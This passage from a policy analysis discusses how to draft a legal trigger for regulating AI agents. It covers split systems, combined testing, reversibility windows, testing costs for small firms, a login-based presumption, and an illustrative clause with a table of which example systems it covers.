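An operator could divide a system into parts that each stay below the legal threshold. For example, one agent reads invoices and writes payment orders to a file, but has no access to money. A simple program that makes no choices then pays every order in the file. Together, they may pay any fraudulent invoice that arrives.

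Dividing a system into parts is hard to regulate because it is often good practice. IMDA advises against a single "all-powerful" agent and recommends several with narrow roles. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions that part requires. A rule should let operators divide a system but assess the parts together, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do for linked components that serve a high-risk purpose. If there is no listed purpose, the rule could treat two parts as one system when the first can trigger an action by the second without a person's approval.

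The tests would then have to cover the agents in combination. Five agents form ten pairs, and 20 form 190, but testers can skip any pair that never exchanges anything.

Deciding where the combined system ends is harder. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that existing definitions don't make clear where a system's boundaries are when several components work together, or which company has the provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and doubt that making providers disclose information is enough to solve it. If the café's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, treating them as one system would make each business answer for software it can't inspect. A workable limit might be to treat parts as one system only if the same operator has connected them.

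### Late effects and the cost of testing

People may discover an agent's effects only after they can no longer be reversed. Suppose an agent overwrites 3,000 customers' addresses, the company keeps backups for 30 days, and the first customer complains after 45. An inspector who asked on the first day would have been told that the change was reversible. A company should therefore have to compare how long it can reverse an action with how long mistakes usually take to be discovered. Some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, may be detectable only after hundreds of decisions, so the company also has to keep its logs long enough for someone to detect such harms.

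Small firms would find these duties hardest to afford. A €4,000 test is a small expense for a bank, but it could cost a café more than its agent saves in a year. Routine updates can add to the cost. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new versions of operating systems and software libraries among the changes that may require reassessment of a high-risk system under the AI Act, depending on their effect. Testing would cost less if the developer tested a standard configuration once for all its customers. The café could then rely on that test as long as it stayed within the tested permissions.

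A presumption can also save the regulator work. If a system has the login for a risky action, the law could presume that the system can take that action without approval. The operator, which has the records, would then have to prove otherwise. Large companies can more easily afford experts to rebut the presumption, but even a café can use the cheapest rebuttal, which is to remove the login and show the inspector the settings.

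### An illustrative trigger clause

The following clause is an illustration that no legislature has proposed. Its categories resemble those in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which groups permissions by everyday consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. Such categories still apply when a system's tools change. Suppose a covered system must have a log, a limit on its actions and a test before use.

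1. This law applies to software that can do any of the following without a person approving the particular action:
   - pay or commit more than €1,000 in a day;
   - send messages or files to anyone outside the operator's organisation;
   - change or delete data or software that other people rely on, unless the operator has shown in a test that it can restore them within a day.
2. Approval counts only if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to refuse.
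3. Components that an operator has connected are one system if one can set off an action by another without such approval.
4. The operator must classify the system before use, and again before any change to its permissions, tools or model takes effect.
5. If the system holds a login that allows one of these actions, the law presumes that it can take the action without approval, unless the operator proves otherwise.

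| System | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Email assistant that drafts replies for a person to send | No, if the operator has blocked it from sending |
| Email assistant that sends replies itself | Yes |
| Coding agent with access to the live system that customers use | Yes, unless restoring is quick and proven |
| Fixed script that pays 40 salaries, €120,000 in total, each month | Yes |

For email, the clause is too broad because it covers automatic replies telling senders that an employee is on holiday. It is also too narrow, because an assistant that emailed everyone's salary to the whole staff would fall outside it, as the message never leaves the organisation.

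The coding agent is the clearest case. If a separate program automatically releases whatever the agent writes, the two count as one system, so the operator can't avoid the clause by taking away the agent's access to the live system. Standing approvals wouldn't help either, because they aren't approval of the particular action. For example, a user of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, can permanently approve a type of command for a project, according to IMDA. But the exception for quick restoration may be too generous. An agent could shut down a hospital's records for six hours, and patients might come to harm even if the operator restored the records within the day.

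The script pays the same people the same amounts every month, so testing its choices would be pointless. The clause could exclude both the script and the holiday reply by adding one of Schuett's technical elements, so that it applies only if a trained model helps to choose the action, the amount or the recipient. But IMDA notes that some agents run on fixed rules, and a badly written stock-ordering program can spend thousands of euros without a trained model. The added element makes sense if the law is about unpredictable choices, but not if it is about unsupervised payments.

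The daily limit also leaves a gap, since a system that spends €900 every day would spend €328,500 a year without being covered. An additional annual limit would close it. The clause doesn't mention running time because a harmful payment takes only a second. Running time would be more useful for deciding how often somebody has to review the logs.

With or without the technical element, the clause doesn't cover software that only gives advice. Software that calculates a credit score doesn't move money or send messages, even if a lender nearly always follows the score. To cover such software, the law would need a second trigger based on how much people rely on the output, but employers in New York can change their stated reliance by adjusting the weight they assign to it.
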